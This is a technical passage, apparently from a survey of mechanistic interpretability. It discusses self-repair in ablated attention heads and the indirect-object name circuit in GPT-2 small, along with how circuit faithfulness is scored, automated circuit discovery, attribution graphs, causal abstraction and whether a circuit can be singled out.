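Self-repair must have at least one cause other than dropout, because this model showed it despite being trained without dropout. Earlier researchers had suspected dropout because it switches off random parts of a network during training, which favors networks with backup components.

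Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They measured

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the score of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct contribution to that score. Suppose a head contributes 0.5. If an ablation removes all of this but the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

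Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete. The amount varied greatly between heads, and between tokens for the same head, and sometimes the score even rose after the ablation. No fixed correction can therefore turn the effect of an ablation into the size of a component's contribution. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about deciding whether a head belongs in a circuit, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after partial repair. This reasoning applies to the most important heads, but not to borderline ones or those whose loss the network repairs completely.

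### Where the missing damage goes

Some self-repair happens without any component taking over. Before a transformer turns its final vector into scores, it divides the vector by a number $S$ that is proportional to the vector's length. Ablating a head that favours the right token usually shortens the vector, so the model then divides by a smaller number, $S'$, which enlarges all the remaining contributions. If nothing else reacts, the score changes by

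$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the right token has a score of 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score then changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, which they regard as a rough figure. Rescaling affects the logit difference much less. With a margin of 3, the same rescaling adds only 0.06.

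Erasure can also look like repair. Suppose an early head adds 1 point to a score and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. The self-repair is 0.7, even though nothing has replaced the head. Here ablation correctly measures the head's net effect, while the direct effect overstates it.

Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often did much of the repair in the last MLP layer, frequently by erasing less than usual. In Llama-7B, the strongest repairer among the layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons that do the repair differ from prompt to prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers for more than 16% of the tokens examined.

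A true backup performs the missing operation itself. The best-documented cases are in GPT-2 small's name circuit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main heads that copy the name reduces the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight backup heads raise their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the three heads but held the backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' reaction had been limiting the damage. This fall is smaller than the 1.11 points that the backups had added, perhaps because other components reacted in turn.

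Heads are never ablated in normal use, so it is puzzling that models have backups for them. Rushing and Nanda suggest that heads in several layers can do the same job, and that the first to do it also signals that the job is done. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the main heads normally receive, the backups also started to copy names. Self-repair could therefore be a by-product of how a model builds up its answer. But Rushing and Nanda also mention heads that don't seem to have backups, including those that attend to the previous token.

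### Were the backups already active?

An analyst can find out what compensated for an ablated head by recording every later component's direct contribution before and after the ablation. Suppose the head contributes 2 points to the margin, but ablating it lowers the margin by only 0.5. A later component that goes from $-1.5$ to 0 has stopped erasing part of the head's contribution, while one that goes from 0 to 1.5 looks like a backup. In either case, freezing the component at its normal output during the ablation makes the margin fall by the full 2 points. Freezing therefore shows which component compensated, but the analyst needs its original contribution to tell erasure from backup.

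Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that even a component that ends up supporting the answer may not have switched on. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers set this signal to several levels $\lambda$. At 1 it had its normal value, at $-1$ it had the value from a matching statement with the opposite verdict, and 0 was halfway between. Within this range, the contribution of a later component $r$ was nearly a straight line:

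$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

For example, if $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is $-1$, the component normally lowers the margin by 0.5 but raises it by 0.5 when the signal is at 0. The component responds to the signal in the same way in both cases, but an analyst who had only these two measurements might report a backup that switches on after damage.

Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those 68 sloped against the signal. Lines fitted at three levels also predicted the contributions at two intermediate levels fairly well. This is good evidence against a sudden switch on this task. The results don't show how common such components are, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output weights favoured or opposed words for truth and falsity.

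They also tested ten heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit, and seven followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. A negative slope means a head contributes more as the original signal weakens, as a backup does. Gong and colleagues likewise found that the backups' response grew gradually as they removed more of the main heads. The two accounts differ mainly over whether these heads count as a reserve. A published circuit should include the heads if they affect the answer in the undamaged model. If they matter only after an ablation, they help to explain the ablation result but not the model's normal behaviour.

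The two groups' figures for rescaling also seem to conflict, but both may be right. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the reaction they examined to rescaling, compared with 30% in the earlier work. However, they replaced activations with natural values and measured a difference between scores, which rescaling affects less than a single score. The two percentages also have different bases.

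Components often oppose each other even without an ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, a layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. Interventions showed that the correction grew with the size of the earlier contribution. Ablating a layer in these models therefore also removes some of the correction that would have followed. This general pattern is absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads found there.

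### When an average hides the mechanism

Joint ablations can reveal backup components that single ablations miss, but it matters how an analyst summarises the results. For example, a circuit may have two inputs, $a = b = 1$, where removing an input sets it to 0. Removing either input leaves the output unchanged if the output is the larger of the two, but reduces it to 0 if the output is the smaller.

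The Shapley value is a popular way to divide the credit. It averages the damage from removing a part over all possible orders of removal. If the output is the larger of $a$ and $b$, the first removal leaves it unchanged and the second lowers it by 1, while if the output is the smaller of the two, the first removal lowers it by 1 and the second has no effect. Each input is removed first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is one half in both cases. It is also one half if the output is the average of $a$ and $b$.

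What separates these cases is the interaction, the quantity behind the test that Kadu and colleagues ran on two heads. With $\Delta$ for the damage from each removal, it is

$$I = \Delta_{ab} - \Delta_a - \Delta_b$$

| Output | Damage without $a$ | Damage without $b$ | Damage without both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of $a$ and $b$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | +1 |
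| Smaller of $a$ and $b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | −1 |
| Average of $a$ and $b$ | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022), Fakhar and Hilgetag studied a small network that played an arcade game. They compared the effects of single lesions with Shapley values, which estimate each part's contribution from many combinations of lesions. They found that the single lesions gave a biased picture and missed important contributions. Shapley values rank parts better, but as the toy cases show, a ranking doesn't reveal how the parts work together.

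In GPT-2's name circuit, removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The interaction is therefore positive, as it is for a function that returns the larger of its two inputs. An analyst can't find such interactions by testing every combination of heads, because the model has 144 heads and each one doubles the number of combinations.

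Gong and colleagues therefore remove a known set of heads and measure how much the effect of ablating each remaining head grows. In the toy cases, removing $a$ first raises the effect of removing $b$ from 0 to 1 if the output is the larger of the two, and lowers it from 1 to 0 if the output is the smaller. This change is exactly the interaction. They also prove that measuring each component separately in the intact model sometimes cannot distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

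The method scored 0.941 at ranking the eight known backups above other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. The score fell to about 0.40 when other sets of three heads were removed first, even though their removal caused similar damage, so the method depends on the analyst removing the right heads. It also performed less well beyond this example. In twelve tests on four kinds of heads, the rank agreement between how much a head's effect grew and how much it actually repaired averaged only 0.12.

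Interactions aren't always large. In a second study, Yavuz had three small models answer questions that require two facts and, for each question, tested every subset of a group of twelve neurons. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a question about only the first fact. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons showed a clear interaction. But Yavuz had selected the neurons by their measured or estimated effects in the intact model, which is a poor way to find backup neurons that matter only when others are disrupted.

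### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists often want stronger evidence than a single lesion can give. They look for a double dissociation, in which damage in one place impairs task X but spares task Y, while damage in another place does the reverse. This rules out the possibility that one task suffers more from any damage because it is harder. Many have also taken it as evidence that the two tasks depend on separate modules.

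Two units can show a perfect double dissociation even when both contribute to both tasks. Suppose units $a$ and $b$ each have an activation of 1. Task X succeeds if $2a + b$ is at least 1.5, and task Y succeeds if $a + 2b$ is at least 1.5. Without $a$, the total is 1 for X and 2 for Y, so only X fails. Without $b$, only Y fails.

David Plaut showed this in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), using a trained network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Damage to one set of connections impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe damage to another set did the opposite, even though neither set was dedicated to one kind of word. Lesions of the same type and size could also have different effects, so a pair of contrasting patients may not be typical of damage to those regions. In the simulations by Young and colleagues, inferences from double dissociation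 were among those that assigned functions to the wrong structures.

Researchers can make the same mistake when they report that removing one circuit harms only one behaviour and removing another harms only a second. In the toy example, task Y seems not to depend on $a$ at all when it is scored as pass or fail, but removing $a$ lowers the total for Y from 3 to 2. Researchers should therefore measure how much each margin falls, as well as which answers change, before they describe two circuits as separate.

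## Assembling a circuit and scoring it

Ablating and patching components one at a time gives an analyst a list of parts that affect a behaviour. To turn the list into a circuit, the analyst has to find out which parts feed which, then check that these parts still produce the behaviour when everything else is ablated. Papers usually report the result of this check, called the circuit's faithfulness, as a single percentage, which depends on the analyst's choices as well as on the circuit.

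### Tracing the name circuit back from the answer

The circuit for the Mary and John sentence is the most studied one in any language model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced it in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They call the task indirect object identification, because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". They generated sentences for the task from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. The model scored the right name above the other one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, and the average margin was 3.56.

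A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. To test whether the model does this, Wang and colleagues needed contrast sentences that lacked only the relevant information. They filled the same templates with three different names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the shop, Sarah gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name occurs twice and there is no single right answer. An average over the original sentences would have been a poor replacement value, because they all repeat a name and the average would preserve that information.

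They then worked backwards from the output. For each head, they took its output on the three-name sentence and inserted it only into the head's direct route to the scores, leaving all other heads as they were. They call this path patching. Patching three heads in the late layers sharply lowered the margin, so these heads normally push the scores towards the right name. Patching two others raised the margin, so they normally push the scores away from the right name.

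To find out what the three heads do, Wang and colleagues looked at their attention and then at their weights. At the last word, an average of 59% of the heads' attention went to "Mary". The researchers then applied each head's weights to the vector for a single name, as if the head attended to nothing else. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of 1,000 trials, compared with under 20% for an average head. This tests whether the heads copy names, not just whether they matter. Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers.

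The next step was to explain why these heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John". A head's attention depends on how well a query, computed at the current position, matches a key computed at each earlier one. By patching only the routes into the name movers' queries, the researchers found four earlier heads whose replacement moved attention back to the first "John". They repeated the step from those four heads and arrived at heads that detect the repetition. The completed circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

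| Group | Claimed operation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Record at each word which word came before it | Attention in random text |
| Duplicate token heads | Signal that "John" has occurred before, and where | Attention in random text; patches with altered positions |
| Induction heads | Supply the same signal by another route | Attention and copying in random text; patches with altered positions |
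| Inhibition heads | Steer the name movers away from "John" | Patches into the name movers' queries |
| Name movers | Copy "Mary" to the output | Direct patches; copying test |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the names they attend to | Direct patches; reversed copying test |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name if the name movers are ablated | Direct patches after that ablation |

Some of the most precise results come from patches that altered positions. When Wang and colleagues changed which position the duplicate and induction heads pointed to, the margin fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the margin fell less than 8% as much. The duplicate and induction heads therefore pass on a position in the sentence rather than the name itself.

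The evidence is less complete for the duplicate and induction heads, where Wang and colleagues say they lacked time for some checks. They also left the MLP layers intact in all the main experiments. Ablating any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together made the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only when the MLP layers work normally.

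### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences. The average margin fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

A circuit can pass this test although half of the mechanism is missing. If a model contains two identical circuits and either is enough, an analyst who has found only one will measure perfect faithfulness. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. They removed the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the whole model $M$, and compared the remaining margins $F$:

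$$\left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right|$$

In the example with two circuits, removing the known circuit leaves none of its components, but the model still contains the second circuit, which works, so the difference is large. A complete circuit should show a small difference for every possible $K$.

With 26 heads, there are about 67 million such sets, so the researchers could test only a sample. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small differences. But a search that added heads one by one to maximise the difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's full margin. The sets it found mixed heads from several groups in no recognisable pattern. The circuit is therefore incomplete by the researchers' own standard, and this result does not show what is missing.

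Minimality means that the circuit has no superfluous heads. A backup head has no effect while the main heads work, so for each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal made that head matter. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the full margin. This is a low standard, because the researchers could choose the most favorable set for each head.

They also scored a smaller circuit that left out the negative and backup heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, closer than the 26-head circuit, so ranking the two by faithfulness alone would have favored the one with less of the mechanism. Removing random sets of heads showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, though the more aggressive search found equally large failures in both circuits.

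The account also led to a new prediction, the kind of test Lindsay recommends. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" too should make it less accurate. Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. The margin fell to 1.23, and the wrong name scored higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. In control passages that mentioned John a third time instead, the margin rose slightly. These results support the claim that the model detects repetition, but they don't test which heads do so, and Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

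### What the percentage depends on

The 87% is a plain ratio of two margins. Most researchers now also subtract the margin $m(\varnothing)$ that is left when they ablate every component:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A faithfulness score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means it matches the full model. Suppose the full model's margin is 4.0 and the circuit's is 3.3. If the fully ablated model's margin, the baseline, is 0.5, faithfulness is $2.8/3.5 = 0.80$. If the ablation leaves more useful information in place and the baseline is 2.0, faithfulness is only $1.3/2.0 = 0.65$. Replacement values from sentences with the opposite answer can push the baseline below zero. With a baseline of $-4.0$, the same circuit scores $7.3/8.0$, or about 0.91. A reader can compare such scores only if the paper reports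 all three margins.

In practice, a different ablation changes the circuit's own margin too. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the name circuit again under several reasonable variations:

- Cutting individual connections, instead of replacing a head's output for all later components, raised the score substantially.
- Values from a random three-name sentence gave lower scores than averages over many such sentences.
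- Ablating at every word, and not only where the circuit specifies no role for a head, lowered the score.
- Sentences that begin with the repeated name scored differently from sentences that begin with the other one.

The version closest to the original hypothesis cut individual connections at the specified words, and its median score was well over 100%. This means the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model did, so something outside the circuit must normally reduce the margin between them.

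The score also depends on whether we average the margins before taking the ratio or average the ratios themselves. Suppose the full model has margins of 4.0 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0. The ratio of the totals is $4.0/4.5$, or 89%. The average of the separate ratios, 75% and 200%, is 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also found that averaging the ratios gave a higher score for the name circuit. Scores varied widely between sentences, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's margin was close to zero. An average near 100% can therefore hide scores far above 100% on some inputs and far below it on others.

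Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with zeros suits a circuit that should include the decision to produce a name, while replacing them with averages suits one that only has to choose between names. This justifies some of the differences between the studies, but not the choice of averaging order, which is unrelated to any task.

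### Stricter tests of published circuits

Around the same time, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) evaluated published circuits with three new statistical tests that did not rely on one average. For equivalence, the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the inputs and lower on the other half. For independence, the scores of the model without the circuit should be unrelated to those of the intact model, since none of the relevant information should remain. For minimality, removing each connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a randomly added one.

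Two circuits that engineers had built into small models passed all three tests, but none of the four that researchers had discovered in trained models did. The circuit for continuing a repeated sequence passed the tests of independence and minimality, and one for completing documentation of computer code (the docstring circuit) passed only minimality. The name circuit and a GPT-2 circuit for choosing a later year than the one in the text (the greater-than circuit) failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the name circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

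A circuit can fail the equivalence test and still reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, as it would if its margin were 0.01 too small on every sentence. Shi and colleagues found that all four circuits were much more faithful than random ones, and the name circuit outperformed even random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. So the circuits capture real structure, but they include unnecessary parts and leave out relevant information.

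uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which a circuit does worst. For each circuit, they sampled a million pairs of an input and a corrupted input that supplied the replacement values, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the circuit and of the full model. For the name and docstring circuits, the worst divergences lay more than five standard deviations above the mean. The greater-than circuit had much milder failures, although Shi and colleagues had found it to be the most bloated. Its surplus connections may have helped, since a larger part of the model has more ways to agree with the whole.

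Some extreme values are inevitable among a million pairs. They are more serious if they have something in common, and Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the name circuit's failures in this study as systematic for certain types of input. A list of those types would be more useful for predicting a model's behaviour than a more precise average.

### Automated search

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so most circuits now come from algorithms that search the network's graph of connections. ACDC, published in 2023, automates the backwards trace. It starts with every connection in place, works from the output towards the input, and replaces the signal on one connection at a time with its value from a corrupted input. If the model's output changes by less than a threshold, ACDC permanently removes that connection. The order of removal can affect the result. If two connections do the same job,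 ACDC removes the one it tests first, and the other then becomes essential.

ACDC has to run the model at least once for every connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids this by estimating all the effects from slopes. If a connection carries the signal $a$ on the normal input and $a'$ on the corrupted one, the estimated effect on the margin $m$ is

$$(a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

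The estimate fails when the slope at the starting point differs from the average slope over the change made by patching. Suppose the margin rises one-for-one with a signal until the signal reaches 1, then stays flat, and patching would take the signal from 2 to 0. The margin would fall by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slopes at several points between the two inputs. When the signal is 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, the slopes are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of $-2$ gives the correct effect, $-1$.

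Both versions still evaluate each connection separately, whereas learned masks evaluate them together. The algorithm gives every connection a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its normal signal gets through. It trains these numbers to keep the model's output the same while making as many of them as possible small. The analyst then keeps the connections with high numbers. Learning a mask needs much more memory than the gradient methods.

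To compare such methods, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that doesn't depend on one circuit size. Each method produces circuits with between 0.1% and 100% of the connections, and the benchmark plots their faithfulness against their size. One score is the area under this curve, which is higher when a method finds components that help the model do the task. The other is the area between the curve and the line at 1, which counts any departure from the full model's behaviour, including doing better than the model. A circuit that leaves out components such as the negative name movers may therefore look better on the first score and worse on the second.

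On the name task, the area between the curve and 1 came out as follows, where 0 is best:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching every connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that EAP and EAP-IG only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, because the method is slow, or that the separate effects of connections poorly predict the effect of cutting many at once. The second problem also arose with backup heads. EAP-IG did best on average across all tasks and models.

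A method can get a low score here without finding a small, faithful circuit, because sizes below 5% of the connections make up only a twentieth of the area. If its circuits matched the model perfectly from 5% upwards and recovered nothing at smaller sizes, it would still score 0.05 at worst. The left end of the curve shows how faithful the circuits are when they are small enough to read.

### How researchers score circuits in 2025 and 2026

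Evaluation has since moved away from a single percentage, though not everywhere. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used Mueller and colleagues' scores. Combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, scores each circuit in six ways because rankings of methods can reverse when the ablation changes. Besides patching and ablation, it checks whether rerunning discovery on new samples of the data finds the same circuit, whether the circuit survives several kinds of corrupted input, and whether it transfers to another task.

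*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) still takes a simpler approach. It applies EAP-IG to four models and keeps the smallest circuit whose faithfulness reaches 85%. It computes faithfulness for each pair of sentences and then averages, the order that inflated the name circuit's score. Because the 85% threshold is also used to choose the circuit, reaching it isn't independent evidence of how good the circuit is.

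Tests on varied wording have given discouraging results. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for circuits that EAP found for the name task in GPT-2, each with 5% of the connections. A circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences scored 0.07 on such sentences, $-0.28$ on passive ones and $-0.62$ on sentences about three people. A negative score means the circuit did worse than the fully ablated model. But the circuit also did badly on the type of sentence it was found on, so the low scores may be due more to EAP's weakness at this circuit size than to a change of mechanism between sentence types.

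The most direct criticism came in October 2026, when *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* ran ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and a mask method 30 times per task on benchmark models with known circuits. Among circuits of equal size from the same method, the one with the higher faithfulness score was sometimes the worse circuit, so choosing by score would have meant rejecting a better circuit that the search had already found. How often this happened depended on the ablation used for scoring. The same thing had happened in 2022, when the smaller name circuit scored better than the fuller one.

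Papers also differ in whether the test keeps all of a selected component's outgoing connections or only the selected connections, and this choice can change the score greatly.

### Attribution graphs

The circuits described so far consist of whole heads and MLP layers, which take part in many unrelated behaviours. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a method developed at Anthropic that traces connections between learned features instead. They train a cross-layer transcoder to replace the model's MLP layers. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder computes an MLP layer's output from its input, using a few active features at a time. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

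The replacement is far from exact. In an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original model in 50% of cases. The test was fairly hard, because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and fix the attention patterns at their values on that prompt. The corrected version reproduces the model's output exactly, but only because the researchers built it to do so. Its advantage is that the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product. A source feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ contributes

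$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

to a target feature $t$, and the total input to $t$ is the sum of these contributions. The attribution graph shows the features as nodes and the contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so an algorithm prunes the graph, typically removing 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained influence. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

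Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". It also showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

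The swap is strong evidence for an intermediate step, since the predicted result was a specific new answer and not just damage. Lindsey and colleagues also fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects. But the interventions are not a fully independent test of the graph. They usually pushed features to negative values, which is a larger change than ablation, and often chose the layer where the effect was greatest. They also held the attention patterns fixed in these experiments. For features before the chosen layer, the procedure guarantees that the direct effects agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

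Broader checks gave mixed results. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the corrected replacement and in the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The errors grew with each further layer, and the predicted sizes of the changes could become badly wrong. A graph is therefore more trustworthy about neighbouring steps than about a long chain.

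Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases come from these successes. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. The one-quarter figure is a judgement by the people who built the tool, and no one had checked it against an outside standard.

Many of the failures come from fixing the attention patterns. In one example, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier, but not how the model came to attend to that word. In the name circuit, almost everything of interest concerns how the name movers come to attend to "Mary", so an attribution graph would probably reduce that circuit to an arrow from the first "Mary" to the answer.

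In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* made the method available for models with public weights, so other researchers can repeat this kind of analysis on models whose attention heads they can also inspect.

### Causal abstraction

A faithful circuit shows where a computation happens. To test whether the network implements a particular algorithm, researchers usually use causal abstraction. They write the algorithm as a set of variables, such as "the digit to carry", and align each variable with part of the network's activations. The alignment is good if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same result as making the corresponding change in the network.

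Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. The sum 17 + 25 requires carrying a 1, and 30 + 47 does not. If we run the algorithm on 17 + 25 but take the carried digit from 30 + 47, it outputs 32 instead of 42. The analyst then runs the network on 17 + 25, copies in the aligned part of its activations from 30 + 47, and checks whether it also outputs 32. Repeating this interchange intervention for many pairs gives the interchange intervention accuracy:

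$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,c) \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{algorithm}_{X \leftarrow X(c)}(b) = \text{network}_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b)\right]$$

Here $b$ is the main input, $c$ is the source input, $X$ is the variable, $\Pi$ is the aligned part of the network, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. This test is much more demanding than faithfulness because the network has to produce a specific wrong answer.

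For the carried digit, the best alignment in Llama-3.1 8B reached only 65%, while several alignments reached 99% or more for a variable that held the answer to a multiple-choice question. The search may have missed the right activations, or the model may not carry digits as people do. Ameisen and colleagues found a different procedure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. When they suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. But when they suppressed the features for the 9, it answered 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6.

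Causal abstraction doesn't say how complicated the alignment may be, and this turns out to matter a great deal. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a sufficiently flexible alignment can match any network to any algorithm. A small invented example shows how the alignment can do the work. Take the earlier task of judging whether a cue matches a rule, and a layer that merely stores the cue in one unit and the rule in another, so that later layers have to compare them. An analyst relabels the four possible activation patterns:

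| Cue and rule stored in the layer | Label 1 | Label 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | match | cue A |
| B, B | match | cue B |
| A, B | no match | cue A |
| B, A | no match | cue B |

The analyst copies Label 1 from one input into another, keeps Label 2, and looks up the corresponding activation pattern. If the network does the task correctly, its answer changes exactly as predicted for every pair of inputs. The resulting interchange accuracy of 100% wrongly suggests that this layer has already computed whether there is a match. The layer has computed nothing, because the comparison is made in the lookup table. If the analyst is allowed to swap only one of the two units, some predictions fail.

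Sutter and colleagues also demonstrated the problem in practice. Using flexible alignments, they reached 100% interchange accuracy between an algorithm that identifies indirect objects and language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear alignments. This restriction is sensible, but it assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and earlier examples showed that even a patch along a single direction can succeed by a route the network doesn't normally use. A perfect score therefore means little unless the paper states which alignments it allowed.

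Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that interchange accuracy compares only final outputs. They also require the network's intermediate states, once translated into the algorithm's variables, to match the algorithm's intermediate results. The analyst has to check each step both on its own and together with all the steps before it, because small errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole sequence could be wrong on up to half of them. These checks can reveal an algorithm that reaches the right answer by the wrong steps. But the translation still requires a function, and if that function is too powerful, it can perform the computation that the analyst credits to the network.

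## Whether the evidence singles out one circuit

A circuit can pass every test in use even if many other circuits would pass too. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions leave only one possible value for it. If all we know about two numbers is that they add up to 10, neither number is identifiable, although their average is. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation of a network identifiable if no other explanation meets the same fixed standard. Researchers who report "the circuit" for a task usually assume that no other circuit would pass, because they normally stop searching once they find one that passes.

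### Searching a tiny network exhaustively

A language model has too many possible circuits to test them all, so Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search completely. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

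They then tried to describe each unit in these circuits as a logic gate. A description was valid if they could split every unit's activations into a range meaning 0 and a range meaning 1, and if the gates then correctly gave each unit's value from the values of the units before it. The average circuit had about 536 valid descriptions. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where each would fit. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

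A circuit from another XOR network shows how one unit can have two descriptions. The unit's activation is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when both are 0, and highest when exactly one is 1. If the analyst treats only the lowest level as 0, the unit computes "not both". If the middle level also counts as 0, the unit already computes XOR. Both descriptions fit the rest of the circuit, but the output gets the answer from this unit under the XOR description and can get it from the unit's neighbour under the "not both" description.

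The disagreement is somewhat smaller than the totals suggest. A circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a separate circuit, and some pairs of descriptions differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of values that never occurs. But the unit with three levels is a real ambiguity, which more data from the same four inputs would not resolve.

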